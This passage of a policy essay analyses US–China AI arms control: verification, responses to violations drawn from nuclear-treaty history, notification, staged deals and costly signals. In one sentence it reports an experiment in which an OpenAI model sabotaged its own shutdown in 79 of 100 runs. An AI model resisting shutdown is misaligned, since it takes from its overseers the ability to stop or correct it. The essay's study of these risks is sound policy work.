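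Some specialists are more hopeful. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that governments managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation would include secure and affordable ways to inspect hardware without revealing private data, and a partial monitoring system that governments could quickly expand. Three years later, the inspection methods exist mainly as designs and small experiments, and the monitoring system has not been built.

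Governments could also ask a neutral organisation to inspect everything and report only whether each side was complying. This would remove the trade-off if both sides trusted the organisation to keep secrets and report violations honestly. But Iraq's experience with UN inspectors gives any government reason to fear that its rival's spies would join the staff.

### Would inspectors learn anything new?

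In proposing whole-lab inspection, Choussat and Khoja replied to such fears that rivals can already steal much of what inspectors would see.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors' access threatens a state only if it improves the rival's position beyond what spying has already achieved. The Soviet leadership reasoned similarly when it decided that inspectors would learn little of military importance.

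However, a thief cannot be sure that stolen information is genuine or up to date, and an official inspector could confirm it. The victim often doesn't know what was stolen, so a cautious government will assume that its most important secrets are still safe and refuse to show them. Companies are also trying to make theft harder, so a lasting agreement cannot depend on theft continuing.

The argument is also weaker if foreign spies can see nearly everything inside a laboratory, because they would probably notice a forbidden training run there and the two governments would have less need of inspectors. It is strongest when spies can steal technical documents but cannot rule out forbidden work elsewhere in the company. Inspectors could then provide a lot of reassurance while revealing little new information.

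Both governments would have to be in this position. If China has penetrated American companies more deeply than the United States has penetrated Chinese ones, the United States would learn more from mutual inspections than China would. American officials might welcome that, but it would give Beijing a reason to refuse.

A treaty could exempt data centres that do only military and intelligence work, but cheaters would have an obvious place to hide a training run. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran left a similar gap. As Coe and Vaynman point out, inspectors closely monitored Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. The gap was tolerable because a bomb also needs nuclear material, which would have had to come from a plant the inspectors were watching or from a secret one. The corresponding safeguard for AI would be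 to count the chips going into the exempt sites and keep their number too small for a forbidden training run. Each government would then have to tell the other roughly how much computing power its armed forces and intelligence agencies have, and accept a limit on it.

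## What happens after a violation is found

Inspectors who find a forbidden training run have no power to stop it. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". He argued that a government tempted to cheat will do so even when it expects to be caught, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" its rivals' reaction. He had already studied the possible reactions for RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960).

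*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) explains that Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. He thought sanctions would be hard to sustain, since the injured government may have long-term policies that matter more to it than punishing a past violation. That government could also restore its military position to what it would have been without the agreement. But a state that expects only this response has little to lose by cheating, since it gets ahead if undetected and ends up even if caught, or as Iklé put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured state must be willing to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, even though the injured state would then have to spend more on its military and face a more dangerous rivalry.

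### The response against the clock

A response takes four steps. Somebody detects signs of a violation, investigators establish what happened and who ordered it (attribution), governments decide what to do, and the penalty begins to hurt the violator. Under the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the earlier example, a violator with 25,000 H100 chips needs about 93 days to finish a forbidden run. The times below are invented.

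| Step | Time needed | Day completed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 days | 30 |
| Attribution | 45 days | 75 |
| Decision | 30 days | 105 |
| Response takes effect | 60 days | 165 |

The violator has its model 72 days before the penalty hurts. Better detection would not be enough, because even if inspectors noticed the run on its first day, the penalty would arrive on day 135, after the run had ended. Limiting the number of chips would help more. With 12,500 chips, the run would take 185 days, and the penalty would arrive 20 days before it finished. With 100,000 chips, the run would take 23 days and end before anyone noticed.

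A penalty can still take away much of the violator's gain if it arrives in the months after the training run ends, while the violator is testing the model and putting it to use. A later penalty can also deter if it is severe enough, but it has to outweigh the value of a finished model, which the violator may be able to use to resist the penalty.

### Why a model is harder to take back than a missile

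New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Fifty secret ones would have added only about 3% to either side's force, too few to let it disarm the other. The other side could safely have spent months arguing about the violation. If the violator then conceded, it could have destroyed the extra warheads while inspectors watched.

A single finished AI model may be all the violator wanted. The violator could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. The injured state would have more success targeting the chips, since a model is useless without chips to run on. The model would also become outdated if everyone else resumed development.

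The negotiators of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide defences against missiles, had a similar timing problem. A country could stockpile interceptor missiles in secret and deploy them fairly quickly, but the large radars needed to guide them took five to seven years to build and were too big to hide from satellites. The treaty therefore restricted where each side could put these radars, to give the other side years of warning. In AI, chip factories and large data centres are slow to build and hard to hide, so limits on them would leave more time to respond than a limit on training runs alone.

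### What governments did when they caught a violation

Even a violation that takes years to complete can outlast the response to it. In July 1983 American intelligence discovered a Soviet early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory, and this one was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Builders had probably been at work for a year or more. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) shows how long even a clear case can take to resolve. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking satellites. They also accused the United States of building illegal radars in Greenland and Britain, and offered to stop construction if the Americans did the same. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with past agreements an essential condition for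 new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later.

Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the radar without conditions in September 1989, more than six years after its discovery. Former Soviet officials have said the planners knew the site broke the treaty. They said a lawful site further north would have cost more because it required building on permafrost, and the planners expected Washington to see the violation as a technicality. Some American defence officials suspected a more sinister purpose. Koch and her colleagues count this as the only success among the four cases they studied. American persistence mattered, but so did the arrival of a Soviet leader who wanted better relations.

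Attribution was the main obstacle in the case of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible. The United States could not easily restore the balance either. It had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and, as Roberts points out, was not going to rebuild them in response to Russian cheating. It set up talks with Russia and Britain instead, and doubts about Russian compliance remained when Roberts wrote. A government that considers frontier AI dangerous in anyone's hands would have the same difficulty, because it would not want to respond to one dangerous model by building another.

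Britain and France knew about many of Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty but could not agree on what to do. Early threats to occupy German territory had produced some disarmament, but in December 1924 Allied inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training volunteers and held too much military equipment. Britain cared more about a stable Germany than about strict enforcement, and France felt unable to act alone. The Allies withdrew troops from part of the Rhineland in January 1926 and ended the inspections a year later, with most complaints unresolved. Hitler openly renounced the limits in March 1935. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let him build a navy 35% as large as its own.

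North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the penalties for violating it arrived. Inspectors found discrepancies in its nuclear declaration in 1992, and when they asked to see two more sites, it gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in late 2002 over a secret enrichment programme. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, claiming that its 1993 notice covered the three months the treaty required.

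China blocked the UN Security Council from considering whether North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was legal. According to Koch and colleagues, the Council imposed no sanctions until July 2006, after a series of missile launches, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that October. The United States had considered military action in 1994, but the worst casualty estimates were in the hundreds of thousands or higher.

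Koch and her colleagues think these failures happened mainly because the violator usually cared more about cheating than the others cared about stopping it. That might be less true of AI. If the United States and China both thought a lead in AI could decide their future, neither would lose interest in the other's violations as Britain did in Germany's. They would be more likely to overreact to a doubtful violation.

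### Leaving an agreement lawfully

Most arms-control treaties allow a party to leave after giving notice. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, which is almost exactly the length of the training run in the example.

Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and President Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Perkovich writes that the other side was complying in both cases. Trump also left the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) blames Russian violations for these two withdrawals, and Perkovich agrees that Russia had deployed a missile the INF Treaty banned.

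For a government deciding whether to trust an AI agreement, a lawful exit can be as worrying as cheating. A rival could comply fully for years while building data centres and improving its chips, then give notice when it was ready to move faster than anyone else. Notice gives the others time to restart their own programmes, so an open exit should do less damage than a secret violation, but it helps them only if they can restart about as quickly as the rival. A longer notice period would improve their chances if the departing government respected it. North Korea did not respect the notice period when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

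Agreements can also expire. When New START expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). As that period ended, the Russian press reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better deal that included China (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

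In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) writes that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. These statements do not limit any country's weapons.

### The case for having no treaty

Some American analysts conclude from this history that the United States should not seek an AI agreement at all. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that treating AI as a weapon that inspectors can count is a category error, because AI is a general capability that depends on industrial strength.

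Their main argument is that companies in the United States and allied countries would more or less keep to the limits, because courts and officials there enforce treaties, whereas China's Communist Party is above the law and would make sure that Chinese developers ignored the limits. They believe Beijing favours AI arms control for this reason, and because China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite Germany under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as earlier examples.

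Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China and other rivals the inputs to AI, including chips, the machines that make them, rented computing power, software and skilled people. The United States could do much of this alone and press its allies to join. They cite estimates that the advantage could last five to ten years, with ten possible under strict controls. They concede that existing controls have serious gaps, and mention a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted chips and Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. They also argue that the United States should meanwhile develop AI as fast as possible.

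Dodge and Hochberg are right that secrecy makes cheating easier. A Chinese engineer who discovered a forbidden project would have no free press to tell and no opposition party to investigate it. Perkovich also thinks governments without such checks may find cheating less risky. But Germany in the 1920s, one of Dodge and Hochberg's own examples, was a democracy. Its army had great political influence, and most Germans considered the Treaty of Versailles unjust. A Social Democratic politician described the violations in parliament in December 1926, but this did not stop them.

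Some agreements between enemies have also mostly worked. According to Perkovich, the American and Soviet stockpiles once reached about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads, and the United States and Russia now have roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each. The end of the Cold War explains part of that fall, but in 2018, when relations were already poor, the two countries also completed the reductions that New START required. Koch and her colleagues chose only cases in which somebody cheated, so their study cannot show how often treaties fail. They acknowledge that their sample might look skewed, but reply that agreements nobody ever violated are very rare.

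A treaty can survive some violations and still be worth having. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty with its radar at Krasnoyarsk, but it never built the nationwide missile defence that the treaty was meant to prevent.

China also has reasons to doubt the United States. The American government has left agreements that others were keeping, and it changes its policy on chips from year to year. A Chinese official who read Dodge and Hochberg's article would learn that some American strategists want to hold China back whatever it promises. If each government believes the other will cheat or leave, either can justify breaking an agreement first.

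Denying inputs has the advantage of requiring no trust. But the smuggling that makes a treaty hard to enforce also weakens denial, and denial gives Washington no right to inspect the chips China makes for itself. Denial also does nothing to slow American development. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite an experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown. Anyone who thinks a laboratory might lose control of its AI would consider it dangerous to develop AI as fast as possible.

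### Penalties a violator might believe in

The proposed penalties differ in how believable they are and in whom they would hurt.

#### Sanctions

The threat of economic sanctions has sometimes worked. An American negotiator credited it with helping to persuade North Korea to accept the 1994 deal. But North Korea was small and poor, whereas American sanctions on China would also hurt American manufacturers and consumers. China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, as it did in 2025. The United States and China can also each veto any penalty in the UN Security Council. The draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues proposes sanctions and visa bans, which are believable against a smaller country if the two powers agree, but much less so against either power. Sanctions would mostly hurt businesses and workers who had nothing to do with the violation, and would probably come too late to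 stop a three-month training run.

#### Suspended chip supply

Cutting off chips would hit AI development more directly. Washington can do it quickly, and its export controls show that it is willing to. However, the chips already in China would keep working, so the penalty would slow work on the next model without stopping China from using the forbidden one. If the United States had already followed Dodge and Hochberg's advice and denied China everything it could, it would also have little left to withhold. Beijing has already refused many of the chips that Washington approved, which suggests that it would accept some loss of computing power for independence.

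Cutting off AI chip exports is mainly a penalty for the United States to use against China, because China sells the United States few AI chips. China's nearest equivalent would be to stop exporting the minerals and components that American technology companies need. Nvidia and its suppliers would lose sales if Washington cut off chips, and would probably lobby against it. An agreement could allow a regular flow of chips in return for compliance, which would give China more to lose, but those chips would also help China violate the agreement faster.

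#### Automatic resumption

An agreement could free the other parties from their limits as soon as anyone broke them. This threat is credible because, as in Gan's game, the injured state does better by resuming the restricted work than by waiting. Iklé assumed that punishing a cheater would require an economic sacrifice, but this response would earn the injured state's AI companies the same kind of commercial profits that tempt governments to cheat.

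Resumption is only a restorative measure, though, and it starts late. If the injured state restarts on day 105 of the example with 25,000 chips of its own, it finishes on day 198, 105 days behind the violator. With twice as many chips, it would still be 58 days behind. To be able to restart, it must keep its chips and engineers ready throughout the pause, which also leaves it ready to cheat.

Companies that would profit from resuming the restricted work would also have a reason to exaggerate doubtful evidence against the other country, and a false alarm could end the agreement. A panel of experts could confirm the evidence first, but attribution would then take longer. A more proportionate rule might release the injured state from one limit at a time. Resumption would also hurt everyone the agreement protected, including countries that had no part in the dispute.

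#### Threats to disable a project

The only penalty fast enough to stop the training run in the example is an attack on it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states could deter one another by threatening such attacks. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. The three called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

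The threat of a covert cyberattack is fairly believable, because both countries already break into each other's networks and the attacker could deny responsibility. But the attack might achieve little. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, so a crash may set them back only hours or days. The computer worm Stuxnet, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An attacker would do more lasting damage by quietly corrupting the training, but could not be sure it had worked.

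Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre would be more reliable, but the threat is much harder to believe. The historical evidence on force is mixed. Koch and colleagues found that threatening military action was often the most effective way to induce compliance. But when American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 for obstructing inspectors, the attack was counterproductive. A strike on a data centre could also kill its staff and cut off hospitals or businesses that used the same site.

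Deterrence by sabotage needs a clear line between acceptable progress and a bid for dominance. AI usually improves gradually, so a government might strike too early or wait too long. To be ready to strike, it would also have to break into a rival's data centres before the rival had done anything wrong. The rival might discover the intrusion and conclude that its own compliance offered no protection. It would then have a reason to hide its most important work from both hackers and inspectors.

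## Agreements that require less trust

If no penalty is both quick and believable, governments can look for agreements in which a broken promise does less harm. They can exchange information without giving anything up, divide a large concession into small ones, or reward compliance.

### Hotlines and rules for encounters

Lonergan classifies the US–China AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They might still stop one government from misreading the other. American and Chinese experts cited in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) say that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether their rival had attacked.

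The United States proposed a hotline to Moscow two months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the two governments signed the agreement in June 1963. The Stanley Center (2020) calls the agreement the first exception to the Cold War stalemate in arms control. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the line to keep Moscow from misunderstanding American fleet movements, according to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. But Simon and Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, found it a poor channel for negotiating during a crisis. A hotline also doesn't make a message believable, because a government that had launched an attack would deny it, just as an innocent one would.

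The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further by setting rules of conduct. American and Soviet ships had been bumping each other, and aircraft had been staging mock attacks. The main terms, as listed by the Federation of American Scientists, include a ban on simulated attacks, three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, and a yearly review meeting. Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war without a serious incident. Relations were improving anyway, so the agreement probably deserves only part of the credit.

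The yearly review continued even when relations were much worse. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around an American ship in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing the review, but a Pentagon lawyer argued that it was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow in May (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their own aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

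Both navies could keep these rules without giving up much, and each saw at once when the other broke them. The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, a Chinese study of the American records, concludes that the agreement changed the form of the competition without easing the underlying tension.

China has been a less reliable partner in such arrangements. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed record for the US–China hotlines, partly because Chinese officers need the Communist Party's approval to talk. In August 2022 China cut off all its defence talks with the United States. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) suggests that the more Americans stress a hotline's importance, the better China can show its resolve by not answering. The official AI dialogue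 also lapsed for more than two years after its first meeting (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body that would define AI incidents, exchange information, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. They model it on a 1998 US–China maritime agreement. That agreement is a modest precedent, since Alberque and colleagues found that it requires little more than meetings, which political disputes have often interrupted. The proposed reviews are more promising because they resemble the yearly meetings of the American and Soviet navies.

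Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, opposed a naval incidents agreement with China partly because it would not have bound the fishery patrols and other non-naval vessels that did most of the harassing. An AI channel limited to armed forces would likewise not cover an accident at a private company, like the one at Hugging Face.

### Warning without limits

Under reciprocal warning, each state declares its large training runs in advance but remains free to carry them out. The closest precedent is a 1988 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile test, including the launch and impact areas. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption to the agreement since 1988. Russia says it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START in 2023, and the agreement has now outlasted that treaty.

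In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed on a more ambitious plan, to build a centre in Moscow where their staff would share data from both countries' early-warning systems. The project stalled over missile defence, funding, liability and taxes, and they eventually abandoned it. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last longer than broad and intrusive ones.

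Daley has worked out what reciprocal warning would involve for AI. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and request access if something looked wrong. An undeclared training run above the threshold would be a violation, while a declared and monitored one would be lawful however powerful the resulting model.

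This removes much of the economic obstacle, because no company has to give up a product. It also reduces the temptation to cheat. A state that is allowed to train openly gains only surprise by training in secret, so G in Coe and Vaynman's condition is smaller than it would be under a pause.

Daley thinks both sides would accept the arrangement only if they expect development to continue and don't expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. Each must also expect to lose more from an emergency effort to catch up with a surprise than it could gain by hiding its own work. A leader that believes its lead will last has little reason to join, since warning gives its rival time to respond. The follower may then badly want warning but have nothing to offer in return.

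An agreement to give notice of training runs would still be hard to monitor. Satellites can see a missile launch, so a missing notice soon becomes obvious, but an undeclared training run may leave no public trace. Alberque and colleagues think China may have avoided a launch-notification agreement with the United States partly because American intelligence would learn from the notices when to watch. Notice that a training run will start next month could similarly help foreign hackers choose a target. But China warned the United States before a missile test over the Pacific in 2024 and has had a notification agreement with Russia since 2009, so it does not reject launch notification altogether.

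An agreement that only provides warning would also let both countries keep building more powerful models. It would make surprise less likely, but a laboratory could still lose control of a model that its government had properly declared.

### Taking small steps

Governments could approach a limit in stages, each small enough that a state could tolerate being cheated. Suppose a complete deal is worth 100 points to each state if both comply, but a state that complies while its rival cheats loses 300. A state should then sign the complete deal only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will comply.

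Now suppose the two states divide the deal into ten equal steps. At each step, a state gains 10 points if both comply and loses 30 if its rival cheats. If the state detects cheating before the next step and then stops, its net loss can never exceed 30 points. Starting makes sense if it is more than about 23% confident that its rival will comply. The result is much worse if most of the potential loss comes at the last step, as in the right-hand column below, where a cheated state loses 10 points at each of the first nine steps and 210 at the tenth.

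| When the rival first cheats | Ten equal steps | Nine small steps and a large one |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | −30 | −10 |
| Step 5 | +10 | +30 |
| Step 10 | +60 | −120 |
| Never | +100 | +100 |

A rival that plans to cheat at the tenth step will comply with the first nine, so its record is weak evidence that it will comply with the last. A cautious state would stop with the 90 points it had already gained unless it was more than 95% sure that the rival would comply.

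AI probably resembles the right-hand column, because a single secret training run could bring most of the gain from cheating. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes a staged path to a ban. Countries would start by tracking chips and making limited declarations. The United States and China would then set up secure channels, notify each other of major training runs and invest in prototype verification methods before negotiating the ban. The early stages require little from either side, but moving from notification to a halt is a very large step. Governments could divide that step by gradually lowering a compute cap or by beginning with a pause of a few weeks.

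Carrying out an agreement in stages reduces the loss from misplaced trust, but it takes longer. If each of ten steps took a year, better algorithms could make the original compute limit useless before the last step.

### Testing the instruments before negotiating

Governments can also find out what they are able to verify before they agree on what to limit. The Group of Scientific Experts, whose members came from both sides of the Cold War, began meeting in Geneva in 1976 to work out how countries could jointly detect nuclear explosions by their seismic waves. The group designed a worldwide system for exchanging measurements and tested it in large international exercises in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995 onward. The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 grew out of this work.

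The scientists could do this while their governments still disagreed about a ban, because taking part did not commit any government to stop testing. When serious negotiations began in the 1990s, diplomats had results from real stations to discuss. Daley considers the group an imperfect model for AI, partly because it worked within established arms-control institutions. He suggests beginning with unofficial exercises, or with tests that countries run in parallel.

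Joint testing would reduce the technical uncertainty that opponents of an agreement can exploit. It carries some risk, since a team that learns how a detector works also learns how to evade it. It also cannot create political will. The United States and China both signed the test-ban treaty but never ratified it, and it has not entered into force.

### Sharing the benefits

States can make compliance more attractive by sharing civilian benefits, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear energy. In the earlier numerical example with civilian profits, the surplus from a deal was 3 units and the required chance of detection, τ, was 0.41. If shared benefits raised the surplus to 4, τ would fall to about 0.28. But if the shared technology also raised the chance that a round of cheating would succeed from 10% to 15%, τ would return to about 0.41.

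States therefore take less risk by sharing access to a model over the internet than by sharing chips or model weights, because the provider can withdraw access the same day. Sharing medicines developed with AI is also safer, since they would do little to help anyone train a forbidden model. Daley mentions suspending mutual market access as a possible response to violations. Continued access would also reward states for keeping the agreement.

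This approach suits countries without frontier laboratories better than it suits the United States and China. China has capable models of its own and would hesitate to run its hospitals or factories on a service that Washington could switch off. American officials would have the same objection to a Chinese service. Inspectors would also still have to detect cheating, because sharing gives a state more to lose only if it is caught.

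### Signals that would cost a cheat more

A costly signal must be one that a dishonest government would lose more by sending than an honest one would. Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down was not a signal of this kind.

In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. Giving up those tanks was easier for a government that wanted only to defend itself than for one planning to attack Western Europe, which would have needed them.

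An AI equivalent might be to divide some of the largest data centres into small groups of chips with slow connections between them, as in the proposal described earlier for making large training runs impractical. The sites could still serve customers, so an honest government would lose little, but a government planning a secret run would lose the capacity it needed. Suppose the honest government loses 1 point by making the change, the cheating one loses 4, and either gains 3 from being trusted. Then only the honest government benefits overall. The rival would need to be able to verify the change, which would be weak evidence of honesty if engineers could restore the fast connections over a weekend.

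A government could also give credible evidence that it intends to comply by admitting foreign inspectors to a frontier data centre before asking for the same access, since a government hiding something there would have more to fear from an inspection. Speeches about human control would not be credible evidence, because a government that planned to cheat could make them just as easily.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies could concentrate frontier development in one partnership and let others verify that it had no secret clusters or training runs. The partnership would give up much of its secrecy. But it would also keep China from the frontier by restricting its access to chips, so Beijing might learn only that its rivals were openly building a monopoly.

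Fear of looking weak discourages conciliatory gestures. Weisiger points out that a government that seems too eager for arms control invites its rival to demand concessions in other disputes. Pressure from other countries can help a little, because neither rival then has to move first. Even if a gesture is convincing, a later government could reverse it.

### When adversaries have reached agreements

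In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms-control agreements between adversaries since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that adversaries do not need to trust each other before they reach an agreement. Agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes the other less sure what to expect, even if nobody knows whether the change is for the better.

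Vaynman's theory has two routes to agreement. In the first, which she calls hedging, states that have cooperated informally start to doubt each other and write their understanding down, with light monitoring. In the second, which she calls risking, states that were sure their rival would cheat begin to think it might not, and try a deal with intensive monitoring. Her opening example is the INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. That September, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal for signs of what he might do.

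A change of leadership can make a staged agreement possible, even if, as is usually thought, such changes make promises harder to believe. In the staged example, a government that is 90% sure its rival will cheat should refuse even the first of ten equal steps. If a new leader in the rival country lowers that estimate to 50%, the government should take the first step but still refuse to sign the complete deal at once.

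An American election or a change of leadership in Beijing could therefore create an opening for an AI agreement. By Vaynman's account, rivals this suspicious would need intensive monitoring to use it, and the tools for monitoring AI are mostly unfinished. Political openings can close quickly, so there is a strong reason to develop and test the tools beforehand. But Vaynman's argument is about averages over three centuries and cannot show that any particular change of leader will help.

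### Do weak measures crowd out strong ones?

Modest agreements may satisfy the public and the politicians without reducing the danger. The partial test ban of 1963, for example, moved American and Soviet tests underground. That ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed voters, and so removed much of the pressure for a complete ban. The two countries carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing, and the complete ban took another 33 years.

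A government that intends to race can also use talks as cover. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that states often use negotiations to pursue a competitive advantage in the name of peace. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith on AI safety, and would combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns against signing anything, citing the navies that had planned around the Washington treaty's limits when Japan abandoned the treaty in 1934. That warning applies mainly to binding limits, because a country that only declares its training runs does not have to reorganise anything around its rival's promise.

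Supporters reply that weak measures build the means to verify stronger limits, and the nuclear record gives them some support. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up centres in Washington and Moscow to exchange notifications, and these centres later handled messages under the arms-reduction treaties. Three years after the launch-notification agreement, START I also required the two countries to name the type of missile and share data from its flight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that effective verification could spur AI agreements too.

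Better relations between the superpowers in the late 1980s could explain both the modest measures and the treaties that followed. Still, the modest measures created centres and procedures that were ready when leaders wanted them, which a joint statement of principles would not have done. This is a reason to favour AI arms control measures that produce chip registers, tested instruments and officials who have practised using them.

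If US and Chinese officials use their incident channel to agree on what counts as an incident and examine each one together, they will gain experience in settling disputes over evidence, which any limit on AI would require. If they only exchange general views, both governments could present the channel as progress while learning nothing about each other's training runs.
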